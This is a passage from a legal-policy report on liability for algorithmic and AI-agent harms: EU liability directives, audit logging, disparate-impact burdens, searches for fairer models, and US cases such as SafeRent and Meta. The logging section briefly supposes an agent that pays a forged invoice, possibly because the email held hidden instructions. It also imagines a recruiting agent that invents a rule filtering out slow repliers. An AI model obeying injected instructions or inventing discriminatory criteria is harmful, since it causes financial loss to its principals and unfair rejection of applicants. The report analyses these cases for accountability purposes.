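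The directive does not cover many of the harms that agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they do not use for work. A business could not claim for a customer database that an agent deleted. A person whose agent paid a forged invoice could not claim either, because the loss is purely financial, and nor could an applicant whom a biased agent rejected. Most of the states with published plans are also keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at release, which developers of unpredictable agents will presumably try to use.

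A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems in negligence-type claims, including some discrimination claims, and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rejected applicants in the EU can still use the discrimination directives, but businesses harmed by someone else's agent must rely on national rules of evidence.

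### What an agent's logs would have to record

A right to evidence is of little use if the firm never recorded the evidence. For a conventional screening tool, a score and the data behind it may be enough, but an agent takes many steps, and the harmful one may depend on something it read an hour earlier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes records that run from the source data through the agent's inferences and decisions to its actions and their effects, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

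Suppose a company's agent receives a forged invoice by email and pays it. The bank statement shows only that the money left the account. A court would need much more evidence to decide who was at fault.

| What the log records | What a court could learn |
|---|---|
| The instructions, permissions and spending limits | Whether the company had authorised this kind of payment |
| The model version, settings and connected tools | Whose components were running, and whether a recent update had changed them |
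| The full text of the email and anything else the agent read | Whether the forgery was obvious or contained hidden instructions to the agent |
| Each action, its time and the response from the other system | Whether the agent skipped a check or ignored a warning |
| Requests for approval and the answers | Whether an employee had a fair chance to stop the payment |
| Messages to and from other agents | Where the mistake began |

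The log should include copies of what the agent read, because a link to a web page is useless once the page has changed. It should also include any reasoning the agent wrote down, but experiments would be better evidence. An expert can recreate the situation and run it many times, but only if the developer has kept the same version of the model. If the agent pays the invoice in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when the expert removes a hidden instruction from the email, the instruction almost certainly caused the loss. If the results were 40 and 35, the cause would remain uncertain.

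Discrimination claims need different records. A recruiting agent's log would have to include the people it found and passed over as well as those it contacted. Someone would also have to keep data on age, race or sex, preferably apart from the log so that the agent could not use it. Such records are intrusive, and a leak does more damage the longer a firm has kept them.

Logs are also less convincing when the defendant can edit them. A firm could reduce this problem by regularly giving an outside party a digital fingerprint of its log, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. The fingerprint would not reveal events the firm never logged.

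The records of one incident may also be spread among the model's developer, the supplier of the finished agent and the deployer. Matching them requires a common identifier for each task. Each firm's contract may also keep its records out of the others' control, as Workday's did with applicant data. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their scoring data and any bias-test results before they sign. A large employer may get those terms, but rejected applicants and other outsiders are not part of the negotiation.

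## The business-necessity defence and the search for a fairer model

Even after a claimant obtains the records and proves a disparity, the employer can still prove business necessity. The claimant can then answer with a less discriminatory alternative. When the practice is software, the dispute is largely about whether the firm could have built or bought a fairer model without giving up much.

### Who has to prove what

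Courts and Congress have moved these burdens several times.

| Authority | What the defendant must do | What the claimant must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Griggs* (1971) | Prove that the requirement is related to the job | Prove the disparity |
| *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) | Offer evidence of a legitimate reason | Persuade the court that the reason is inadequate, or show an equally effective alternative |
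| Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Show an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |
| *Inclusive Communities* (2015), on housing | Prove that the policy is needed for a valid interest | Prove that the policy caused the disparity, then show an alternative |

*Griggs* left open which side had the burden of proof on alternatives. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that several federal appeals courts at first required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve it as well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court remarked in passing that a claimant could win by pointing to an alternative, and this became the standard third step.

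*Wards Cove* concerned Alaskan salmon canneries, where nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. Under the Supreme Court's change to the burden of proof, an employer would have won if nobody could establish whether a model's scores were related to the job. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991, so the employer now loses. But Congress defined the third step only by referring to the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, and that law was unclear. Courts still disagree about how effective an alternative must be and how much it may cost.

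In *Inclusive Communities*, a dispute over where Texas placed subsidised housing, the Supreme Court confirmed by five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It also said that defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The division of burdens in the table comes from a 2013 rule of the federal housing department.

Age claims follow a test that is easier on employers. This matters in *Mobley* because the collective that Judge Lin approved covers only age. An employer is not liable if it relied on "reasonable factors other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a city had given proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service to match pay in neighbouring forces. The Supreme Court found this reasonable and did not ask whether the city could have done so with less harm to older officers.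 But the employer must prove that its factor was reasonable, as the Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008).

An older applicant could therefore produce an equally accurate model with a smaller age gap and still lose. The fairer model might help indirectly, because the EEOC's 2012 regulations make it relevant whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce it. Employers may also find juries hard to convince. Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, cite a Pew survey in which more than eight in ten American adults were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. They expect this concern to weaken defences that rest on the supposed objectivity of AI.

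### Validating a selection tool

To prove necessity, an employer usually validates its tool, which means gathering evidence that the tool measures something the job requires. The federal hiring guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC plans to withdraw, recognise three kinds of study:

- A criterion study compares people's scores with a later measure of their work, such as supervisors' ratings.
- A content study checks that the test is a sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist.
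- A construct study shows that the tool measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters in the job.

Machine-learning models mostly depend on the first kind of evidence. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the online lender Upstart produces it. Upstart divides its loan records into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and measures its errors on the part left out. It repeats this until every part has been used for testing, then averages the results.

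The records used in this method contain outcomes only for people the firm accepted. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so a model could wrongly reject good candidates for years without any of those mistakes appearing in its validation data.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst raised a deeper problem in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). A machine-learning model is trained to find whatever predicts its target, so a competently built model will nearly always show the statistical relationship that validation requires. Suppose supervisors gave women lower ratings than men for the same work. A model trained on those ratings would learn to mark women down, and it would look accurate when tested against them. Barocas and Selbst concluded that employment discrimination law would apparently permit such a model unless someone could show that the relationship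 was spurious.

Bains describes a health-care algorithm, affecting millions of patients, that used past spending as its measure of medical need. Because American health systems had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A validation study that used spending as its criterion would have found nothing wrong.

The argument is strongest if courts accept whatever target the firm chose. They don't have to, because a prediction of biased ratings is only as job-related as the ratings. A better target may also be the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues cite research on models that select American tax returns for audit. In that research, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, reduced the disparities. But to prove that an employer's ratings were prejudiced, a claimant would need internal records, which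 are hard to get.

### Equal accuracy with unequal effects

Even when the target and data are fixed, there is usually more than one good model, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. A model that classifies eight of ten applicants correctly makes two mistakes, which could fall on any of 45 pairs of people. A model that wrongly rejects two women has a very different effect from one that wrongly rejects one woman and one man. Which mistakes a model makes depends on small choices, such as which variables the developer keeps, how the developer fills gaps in the data and even the random number that starts the training.

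Suppose an employer knows how 1,000 men and 1,000 women performed as warehouse supervisors, and it tests two models on their earlier records. Each model recommends 516 people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 300 | 277 |
| Women recommended | 216 | 239 |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Correct predictions | 1,600 (80.0%) | 1,590 (79.5%) |
| Good supervisors among those recommended | 380 | 375 |

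Model B's list has 23 more women and 23 fewer men than Model A's. It contains five fewer good supervisors, because 14 of the men it leaves out were good at the job and only nine of the women it adds were. An employer that filled 50 posts at random could expect 36.8 good supervisors from Model A's list and 36.3 from Model B's.

Whether Model B meets the same need depends partly on which court's or agency's standard applies. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", and Model B would fail if they meant that literally. The 1978 guidelines require only substantially equal validity. Procedures for federal bank examiners have used the phrase "approximately equally effective", and the housing department's 2013 rule does not require equal effectiveness. Model B would probably pass under any of these three standards. *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an early appeals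 decision, also held that avoiding some extra administrative cost does not justify a discriminatory practice.

For this employer, half a point of accuracy seems too small to justify the wider gap, especially since interviews would probably catch some of the weaker candidates. The same half-point could be expensive for a lender. With a million applications, the lender would make 5,000 more mistakes, and if half of them were bad loans that each lost $10,000, it would lose $25 million. The fairer model would also benefit many more people at that scale, so the size of the business does not settle the matter, but deciding whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable requires working out what the mistakes would cost.

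### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that, because of multiplicity, a reasonable search for a fairer model should become part of the employer's burden at the second step. If a fairer model of equal accuracy almost always exists, an employer can hardly call its own model necessary without having searched for one. The claimant could still offer an overlooked alternative at the third step.

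Developers are much better placed than claimants to search for a fairer model. They already train and compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate, and could compare how those versions affect different groups at the same time. Claimants may not have the data. In *Mobley*, the rulings that kept Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant records from the plaintiffs also make it very difficult for them to build and test an alternative.

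The proposed duty would require a firm to collect or estimate the demographic data it needs, measure disparities before and after deployment, search for fairer models, and have a procedure for adopting them. The firm would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would expect it to make any change that pays for itself and to follow practices that research has shown to work. A larger disparity would justify a more expensive search. Money already spent on the existing model would not excuse the firm from the duty.

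One objection is that a firm discriminates by race if it chooses a model for its effect on racial groups. The Justice Department's attack on the EEOC's guidelines rests on a similar concern. Black and colleagues reply that choosing between models does not decide any individual application by race, although they accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may be legally riskier. Timing probably matters too, which gives firms a good reason to search for a fairer model before deployment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern, but it accepted that an employer may consider fairness while designing a test.

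### Limits on the search

A court also needs a way to recognise a fairer model, and measured results are not enough. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* with a deliberately absurd rule. The rule accepts everyone in the firm's development data who turned out well, and everyone who applied after the model went into use. It is perfectly accurate on the first group and shows no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants.

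Even a plausible model can perform poorly on new applicants, because a sufficiently complex model can fit almost any existing records. Developers guard against this by testing on data they held back, but in a lawsuit the claimant may have seen all the data before proposing the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore want the court to ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on new applicants, and to be more suspicious of models that are more complex than the firm's own.

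Another difficulty is that a firm might choose between two models that looked identical in development, only for later applications to show that the one it rejected was fairer. It would be harsh to hold the firm liable for that choice, but the firm should arguably switch models once it knows. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging a firm's past conduct on the data it had before deployment. They see later data as a better guide to what the firm should do next, but leave courts to resolve the tension between these two purposes.

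A model must lose accuracy to become fairer only if it is already very accurate, though firms may also argue that some loss is inevitable. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women would succeed in a job. A perfect model would pass only those people, 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Equalising the rates would take 100 wrong decisions, leaving the model 95% accurate. If an employer's model is 80% accurate, a fairer and equally accurate one is therefore mathematically possible, although nobody may know how to build it.

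Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case quickly. Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about its applicants could still efficiently find a model very close to the best one, but real firms have only samples. If a claimant finds a substantially fairer model, that is some evidence that the firm did not search well.

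A simple search can find a fairer model in some cases. Laufer and colleagues trained large numbers of similar models, repeatedly drew 100 of them, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups and tested it on new data. On a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, this cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model. For another type, the gap fell by about one point and usefulness rose slightly. For a third, the gap fell by 1.7 points but usefulness fell too. On a smaller dataset of German borrowers, the search produced no reliable improvement.

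The searches also often passed over the model that turned out to be fairest, so Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for considering and rejecting a fairer model. Black and colleagues would let a claimant use such a rejection as evidence. The two positions are compatible if the court looks at what the firm knew when it rejected the model, which is another reason for firms to keep dated test records.

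### What the Upstart monitor found

The most detailed public attempt to apply these ideas to a working product was at Upstart. In 2020 the advocacy groups NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Student Borrower Protection Center told the company that its use of borrowers' education data could lead to racial discrimination. The three agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores.

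Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close substitute for race. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 0.9 times the rate for White applicants, the monitor's threshold for a meaningful disparity. The monitor then tried different combinations of Upstart's existing variables and adjusted the model's settings. The table includes the two most informative of the resulting models, and a higher error score means less accurate predictions of default and early repayment.

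| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised the ratio to at least 0.9. To decide whether either was accurate enough, the monitor estimated that the existing model's average error would vary by chance by about 10 points in either direction. It reasoned that Upstart had deployed the model knowing it might perform anywhere in that range, so an alternative within the range should also be good enough. Only Model 2 met this standard.

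Upstart objected that the right method is to compare the two models directly on the same data. It also argued that its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible to lenders and investors who are very sensitive to errors.

The hiring example shows how the methods can conflict. With 5,000 records in the same proportions, Model A's accuracy would typically vary by about 0.57 points by chance, so Model B's half-point loss would be acceptable under the monitor's method. But the two models' predictions would differ for 115 people, and Model A's would be correct for 70 of them. That gap is 2.3 standard errors, so Model B would be reliably worse under the direct comparison.

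Upstart's method is better at detecting whether a difference is real, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor's method is odd in that its acceptable range shrinks as the firm collects more data. With 20,000 records, Model B would fail both tests, even though losing half a point of accuracy would cost the employer no more per applicant than before.

Estimates of cost would be a better basis for the decision, but the monitor's were uncertain. Its profit figures assumed that the existing model's predictions were correct, although the monitor had found that the model overestimated defaults. The figures also leave open whose business need counts, since Upstart would earn more fees from the additional loans while its partners' profits fell. In a separate test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the development period was only 0.4 points worse on later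 ones. That suggests small differences may disappear in use, but some information from the later loans was used to choose the alternative.

Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so nobody adopted Model 2. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that the company accepted nearly all the other recommendations but not the standard for accuracy. The monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart, but warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because they have already tuned the existing one to do well on the chosen measure.

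This experience only partly supports the case for a duty to search. The monitor found a fairer model after trying only a few kinds of change, which Black and colleagues reasonably treat as encouraging. But it also reported that, in its experience, fairer models commonly lose some accuracy. A duty to search would achieve little unless the law also specified how much accuracy a firm must give up.

### A test of design

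By this stage, a rule about outcomes has become an inquiry into how the firm built and tested its model. Product liability law has come to involve a similar inquiry. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The claimant usually has to identify that alternative, much as a claimant in a discrimination case has to identify a fairer model.

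The two tests treat cost differently. The design test weighs the cost of the safer version against the harm it would prevent. The company in the care model could spend $1 million a year on a check that reduces expected harm by $1.5 million, so a court applying this test could find the agent defective without it. A court that accepted only an equally effective and equally cheap alternative would not require the check. The design test seems more sensible for AI agents because most safeguards cost money or slow the agent down.

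California has also dealt with the problem of who must search. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction-loader accident, the state's supreme court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the technical evidence. Black and colleagues make much the same argument about developers, so their proposal would depart less from existing law than it may appear to.

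### When the agent chose the method

Necessity is harder to judge when nobody at the firm chose the practice. Suppose a recruiting agent decides to drop candidates who take more than two hours to answer its message, and this removes more women than men. The employer did not write the rule and could not have validated it in advance. *Griggs* required the particular hurdle to be related to the job, so the employer would have to justify the two-hour limit. It might argue that it only needs to justify using an agent, which saves its recruiters time, but the same argument would justify almost any automated system.

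The employer should therefore have to show that people who reply quickly make better supervisors, just as it would if a recruiter had invented the rule. The employer bears the burden of proof, so it loses if it has no evidence. In an age claim, it would also have to identify the factor the agent relied on before it could prove that factor was reasonable. An employer with poor logs might be unable to identify it.

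But the agent's methods may be too varied to separate, in which case Title VII allows a claimant to treat the whole decision-making process as one practice. It would then be fair to let the employer validate the process as a whole, by checking whether the people the agent put forward did better than others the employer hired. Such a study would take months, and an update to the agent could make it obsolete.

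Agents make alternatives easier to test in one respect, because a claimant could propose a different instruction or a ban on certain criteria, and an expert could run the agent with and without the change on the same candidates. But the comparison needs a measure of success, and many of the tasks people give to agents have no correct answer. Firms might exploit this by adding conditions to their definition of good performance, since each one reduces the number of alternatives that satisfy it. A court should be wary of a definition that the employer wrote after the claim began.

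Another alternative is to give the agent less to do. Morris (2025), in *Mobley v. Workday*, suggests that employers could have had people review résumés instead of using Workday's tools, or monitored the tools for bias. Monitoring is a modest requirement. Human review is harder to defend as an alternative because the claimant would need evidence that recruiters produce a smaller disparity, and reviewing thousands of applications by hand is expensive.

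When an agent causes harm once, such as by paying a forged invoice, it is useful to ask whether the firm needed to let it act without approval. Suppose having an employee approve every payment above $10,000 would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $200,000 in expected losses to other people. A court could then find the agent's permissions unreasonable without knowing why the agent paid the invoice.

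## What disparate-impact claims against algorithms have achieved

Few lawsuits about algorithms reach a dispute over business necessity or fairer models. Apart from *Mobley*, much of the American record consists of five cases about tenant screening, insurance, student loans and housing advertisements. These five have produced about $4.9 million and some substantial changes to the defendants' systems, but no final judgment that an algorithm was unlawful.

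### Two tenant-screening products

*Louis v. SafeRent*, which tenants filed in Massachusetts in May 2022, is the clearest success. SafeRent scored rental applicants, and landlords used the scores to decide whom to accept. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the tenants, says that landlords could not adjust the scores and that the scores did not account for housing vouchers, which pay on average more than 73% of the rent. A voucher holder might therefore owe only about $540 a month for a $2,000 apartment. The tenants argued that leaving out vouchers unjustifiably harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

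SafeRent replied that it only supplied reports and that landlords made the decisions. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the tenants, and the judge refused to dismiss the case on this ground, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In November 2024 the court approved a $2.275 million settlement. SafeRent also agreed to stop giving landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants with vouchers. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that the restriction lasts five years and that customers who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

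Massachusetts law forbids landlords to discriminate against people because they receive housing assistance, so voucher holders had a claim that did not depend on race. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers an "income-based" class as well as a class of Black and Hispanic applicants.

An earlier case against the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, went to trial and failed. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to live with her in Connecticut. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after a CoreLogic program called CrimSAFE reported that it had found a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which prosecutors later withdrew. In April 2018 Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic, arguing that this kind of screening disproportionately excluded Hispanic and Black applicants.

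According to Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, the ten-day trial ran from March to November 2022 because the court postponed it partway through. The judge ruled in July 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning but still found for the company. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendant, but that a claimant must show a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the loss of housing.

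WinnResidential had chosen which offences CrimSAFE would search for and how far back, had hidden the details from its on-site staff, and made the final decision. In its default message, CoreLogic told landlords to verify the records and follow their own policies. Arroyo therefore failed at the first step of her claim, and the court did not consider whether the screening was justified. It also reversed her only award, $1,000 plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which CoreLogic had been ordered to pay for obstructing her request for Mikhail's file. Arroyo had done better against WinnResidential. In June 2017, ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission, it let Mikhail move in.

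SafeRent's own formula produced a score that landlords could not change, whereas CrimSAFE filtered records by each landlord's rules. An AI agent that screened tenants by its own methods and sent the rejections would be closer to the SafeRent score, because no human decision would come between the agent's choice and the loss of the apartment. The Second Circuit also left room for liability where a landlord is a "mere conduit" for someone else's policy. But a supplier could argue that the direct cause was the landlord's decision to let the agent act alone. The ruling also gives suppliers a reason to offer many settings and leave the final decision formally to the customer, even if customers rarely change anything.

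### Insurance, student loans and housing advertisements

*Huskey v. State Farm* has moved slowly because the claimants could not see the system they were challenging. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, allege that State Farm's fraud-detection software subjects Black customers to extra paperwork and delay. Wynn says her claim took months longer than a neighbour's and paid for less. They sued in December 2022, and in September 2023 a judge let part of the case proceed because they had offered statistics and connected them to the software.

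Five months later, another judge remarked that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He told the two sides to identify the tools before exchanging data on customers' claims. In January 2025 the court refused to order State Farm to produce further evidence the plaintiffs had requested. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after the plaintiffs sued.

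A public authority can investigate before it sues, which partly solves this problem. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, July 2025) describes the result of one such investigation, into the lender Earnest. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate among borrowers from each applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest also automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, and never tested its models for disparate impact. The company denied breaking the law but paid $2.5 million to settle.

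The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires Earnest to test its lending models every year and to identify events that call for further tests, such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. The company must keep an inventory of its models and their training data. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the repayment history of any loan. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* and *Huskey* have spent years trying to obtain such records. A complaint about unequal outcomes ended in detailed process rules for one company. The settlement came late for some borrowers, since Earnest had stopped using the college default rate in September 2017, nearly eight years before it paid.

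The federal case against Meta probably led to the most ambitious technical change. The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company, then called Facebook, with discrimination in March 2019. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms used race, sex and other protected traits to decide who saw housing advertisements. The complaint accused Meta of intentional discrimination as well as disparate impact, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, so the result can't be credited to disparate-impact law alone. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, which equaled roughly half a minute of its revenue of about $117 billion that year.

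The changes to Meta's system mattered much more than the penalty. Meta stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and it built a system to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* lists targets that covered most housing advertisements. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of these advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. For example, if women made up half of the eligible audience, they had to make up between 40% and 60% of the people who saw the advertisement. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets from January to April 2024. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June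 2026.

These targets were a rare example of an outcome rule that a reviewer could check. But they compared the people who saw an advertisement with the audience the advertiser chose, so an advertiser who chose a mostly White audience could still reach mostly White people. They also measured only who saw the advertisements, and nobody has shown that more people found homes as a result.

*EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, which commentators often add to this list, concerned intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact. The EEOC alleged that the tutoring company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An explicit age limit is intentional discrimination even when software applies it. One applicant exposed the limit by applying again with a later birth date and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing.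 The case shows that ordinary discrimination law applies to software, but it does not show that a plaintiff can win with statistics about unequal outcomes alone.

### Money, speed and judgments

| Case | Time taken | Money | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeRent* | 2½ years | $2.275m | No scores for voucher holders for five years | Settled |
| *CoreLogic* | Nearly 8 years | None | None | Company won after trial and appeal |
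| *Huskey* | Over 3 years by February 2026 | None so far | None so far | In discovery |
| Earnest | Nearly 8 years after the company dropped the disputed variable | $2.5m | Annual testing and detailed records | Settled |
| Meta | 3¼ years from the HUD charge | $115,054 | Numerical targets for who sees housing advertisements | Settled |
| **Total** | | **$4.89m** | | **No final ruling that an algorithm was unlawful** |

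The total is small for such large companies and markets, and not all of it compensates the people affected. Earnest's payment went to Massachusetts, which may use it for borrowers or for other public purposes, and Meta's went to the federal government. Legal fees and the cost of rebuilding systems could easily exceed these payments, but the total excludes both, along with confidential settlements. Even so, a company that looked only at these payments would have little reason to spend much on preventing unequal outcomes.

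Disparate-impact claims were hard to win even before plaintiffs brought them against algorithms. In *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), law professor Michael Selmi found that plaintiffs had won about a quarter of the federal cases he studied in trial courts and about a fifth on appeal. He concluded that the theory had brought little social change outside its original use against written employment tests. He argued that judges were reluctant to find discrimination where they saw no intent.

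*CoreLogic* does not show that algorithms are harder to challenge than older practices. If plaintiffs win one trial in four, they will probably lose any single trial. Selmi's figures also cover decisions but not settlements, which produced all the money in the table. His finding about written tests may even be encouraging for claims against scoring software, since a score from a fixed model resembles a test score. An AI agent that changes its methods from one search to the next is much less like a test.

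### Effects on other firms

Liability is supposed to change the behaviour of firms that nobody has sued, but there is little direct evidence that these cases have done so. No study appears to have compared unequal outcomes at similar firms before and after a major ruling or settlement.

The best indirect evidence comes from companies that sell bias testing. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, joined a lawsuit against a 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from federal credit regulations. They expect the rule to reduce demand for their services, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The firms have an interest in the outcome, but they also know why their customers buy tests. If they are right, some lenders were testing because the law made them. That is evidence of what credit regulation achieves as a whole, including inspections by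 bank regulators, but weaker evidence of what lawsuits achieve.

Hiring provides similar evidence. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the public statements of 18 vendors and found that some tested their models against the four-fifths rule and adjusted those that failed. The legal threshold had therefore influenced the design of products that no court had examined. But the tools of one of those vendors, pymetrics, still had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested.

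Earnest, however, is evidence that the threat of liability does not always lead lenders to test for disparate impact. It began lending in 2014, when most lawyers assumed that federal credit law covered disparate impact, yet according to the state it did no testing. As a young company, it may have thought a lawsuit unlikely or not considered the risk at all.

### The federal withdrawal

The federal government took part in three of the five cases. It sued Meta and supported the tenants in *SafeRent*, and in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the U.S. Department of Justice urged the Second Circuit to set aside the trial judge's ruling in *CoreLogic*. By the time the court decided that case, the government had come to oppose disparate-impact liability.

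In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, review their pending cases and begin repealing the relevant regulations. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate-impact complaints they were investigating. People who had filed them could still sue, but would have to find a lawyer and pay for the investigation themselves. Other agencies then began changing their rules. The effect on private claims differs between fields.

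| Field | Federal action | Can private claimants still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | EEOC closed complaints in 2025, and the Office of Legal Counsel attacked its guidelines in June 2026 | Yes, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII |
| Housing | HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact regulation | Yes, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) |
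| Credit | A rule in force since 21 July 2026 says the federal statute does not cover disparate impact | Disputed, and the Supreme Court has never decided |
| Programmes with federal funding | The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation issued its own rule in June 2026 | No, the Supreme Court ruled out such suits in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |

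The withdrawal most fully affects federally funded programmes, such as police forces, hospitals and public transport. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to discriminate by race, but only federal agencies could enforce the disparate-impact regulations. If a federally funded city used an agent to decide where to send inspectors, and the agent's choices harmed Black neighbourhoods without anyone intending it, residents could not bring a Title VI claim themselves.

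In housing, the statute matters more than the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) objects that HUD's proposal would seriously weaken the department's own enforcement. Removing the regulation would also eliminate the three-step test that the Second Circuit applied in *CoreLogic*, so courts would have to work out the burdens of proof from the Supreme Court's opinions. They still could not dismiss every disparate-impact claim, because *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the Act itself.

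The law is least certain on credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issued the new rule in April 2026, argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects that supports disparate-impact claims under other statutes. The rule still forbids lenders to use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race if they intend it to favour or harm a group, as Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog on consumer lending, explains. A lender that chose postcodes in order to exclude Black borrowers would therefore break the rule. But a lender whose model unintentionally learned the same pattern from old loan records would apparently comply, although disparate-impact claims are most useful against this kind of unintended harm.

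Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit group and the two testing companies filed the first in Washington, DC. They argue that Congress banned discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, that the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs*, and that Congress later refused twice to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026 (National Consumer Law Center, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

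If the lower courts reach this question in the first suit, Consumer Finance Monitor expects them to side with the plaintiffs, but it expects the Supreme Court to be sceptical. It also suspects the government wanted a lawsuit that would bring the issue before that court. The plaintiffs might win on a narrower ground, such as the 32-day period for public comments, but the CFPB could then start again.

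The rule could weaken private claims even if a court strikes it down. The Act protects lenders that rely in good faith on a CFPB regulation, even one that a court later finds invalid. A lender sued over a loan it refused in August 2026 would probably use that defence.

### The argument about racial balancing

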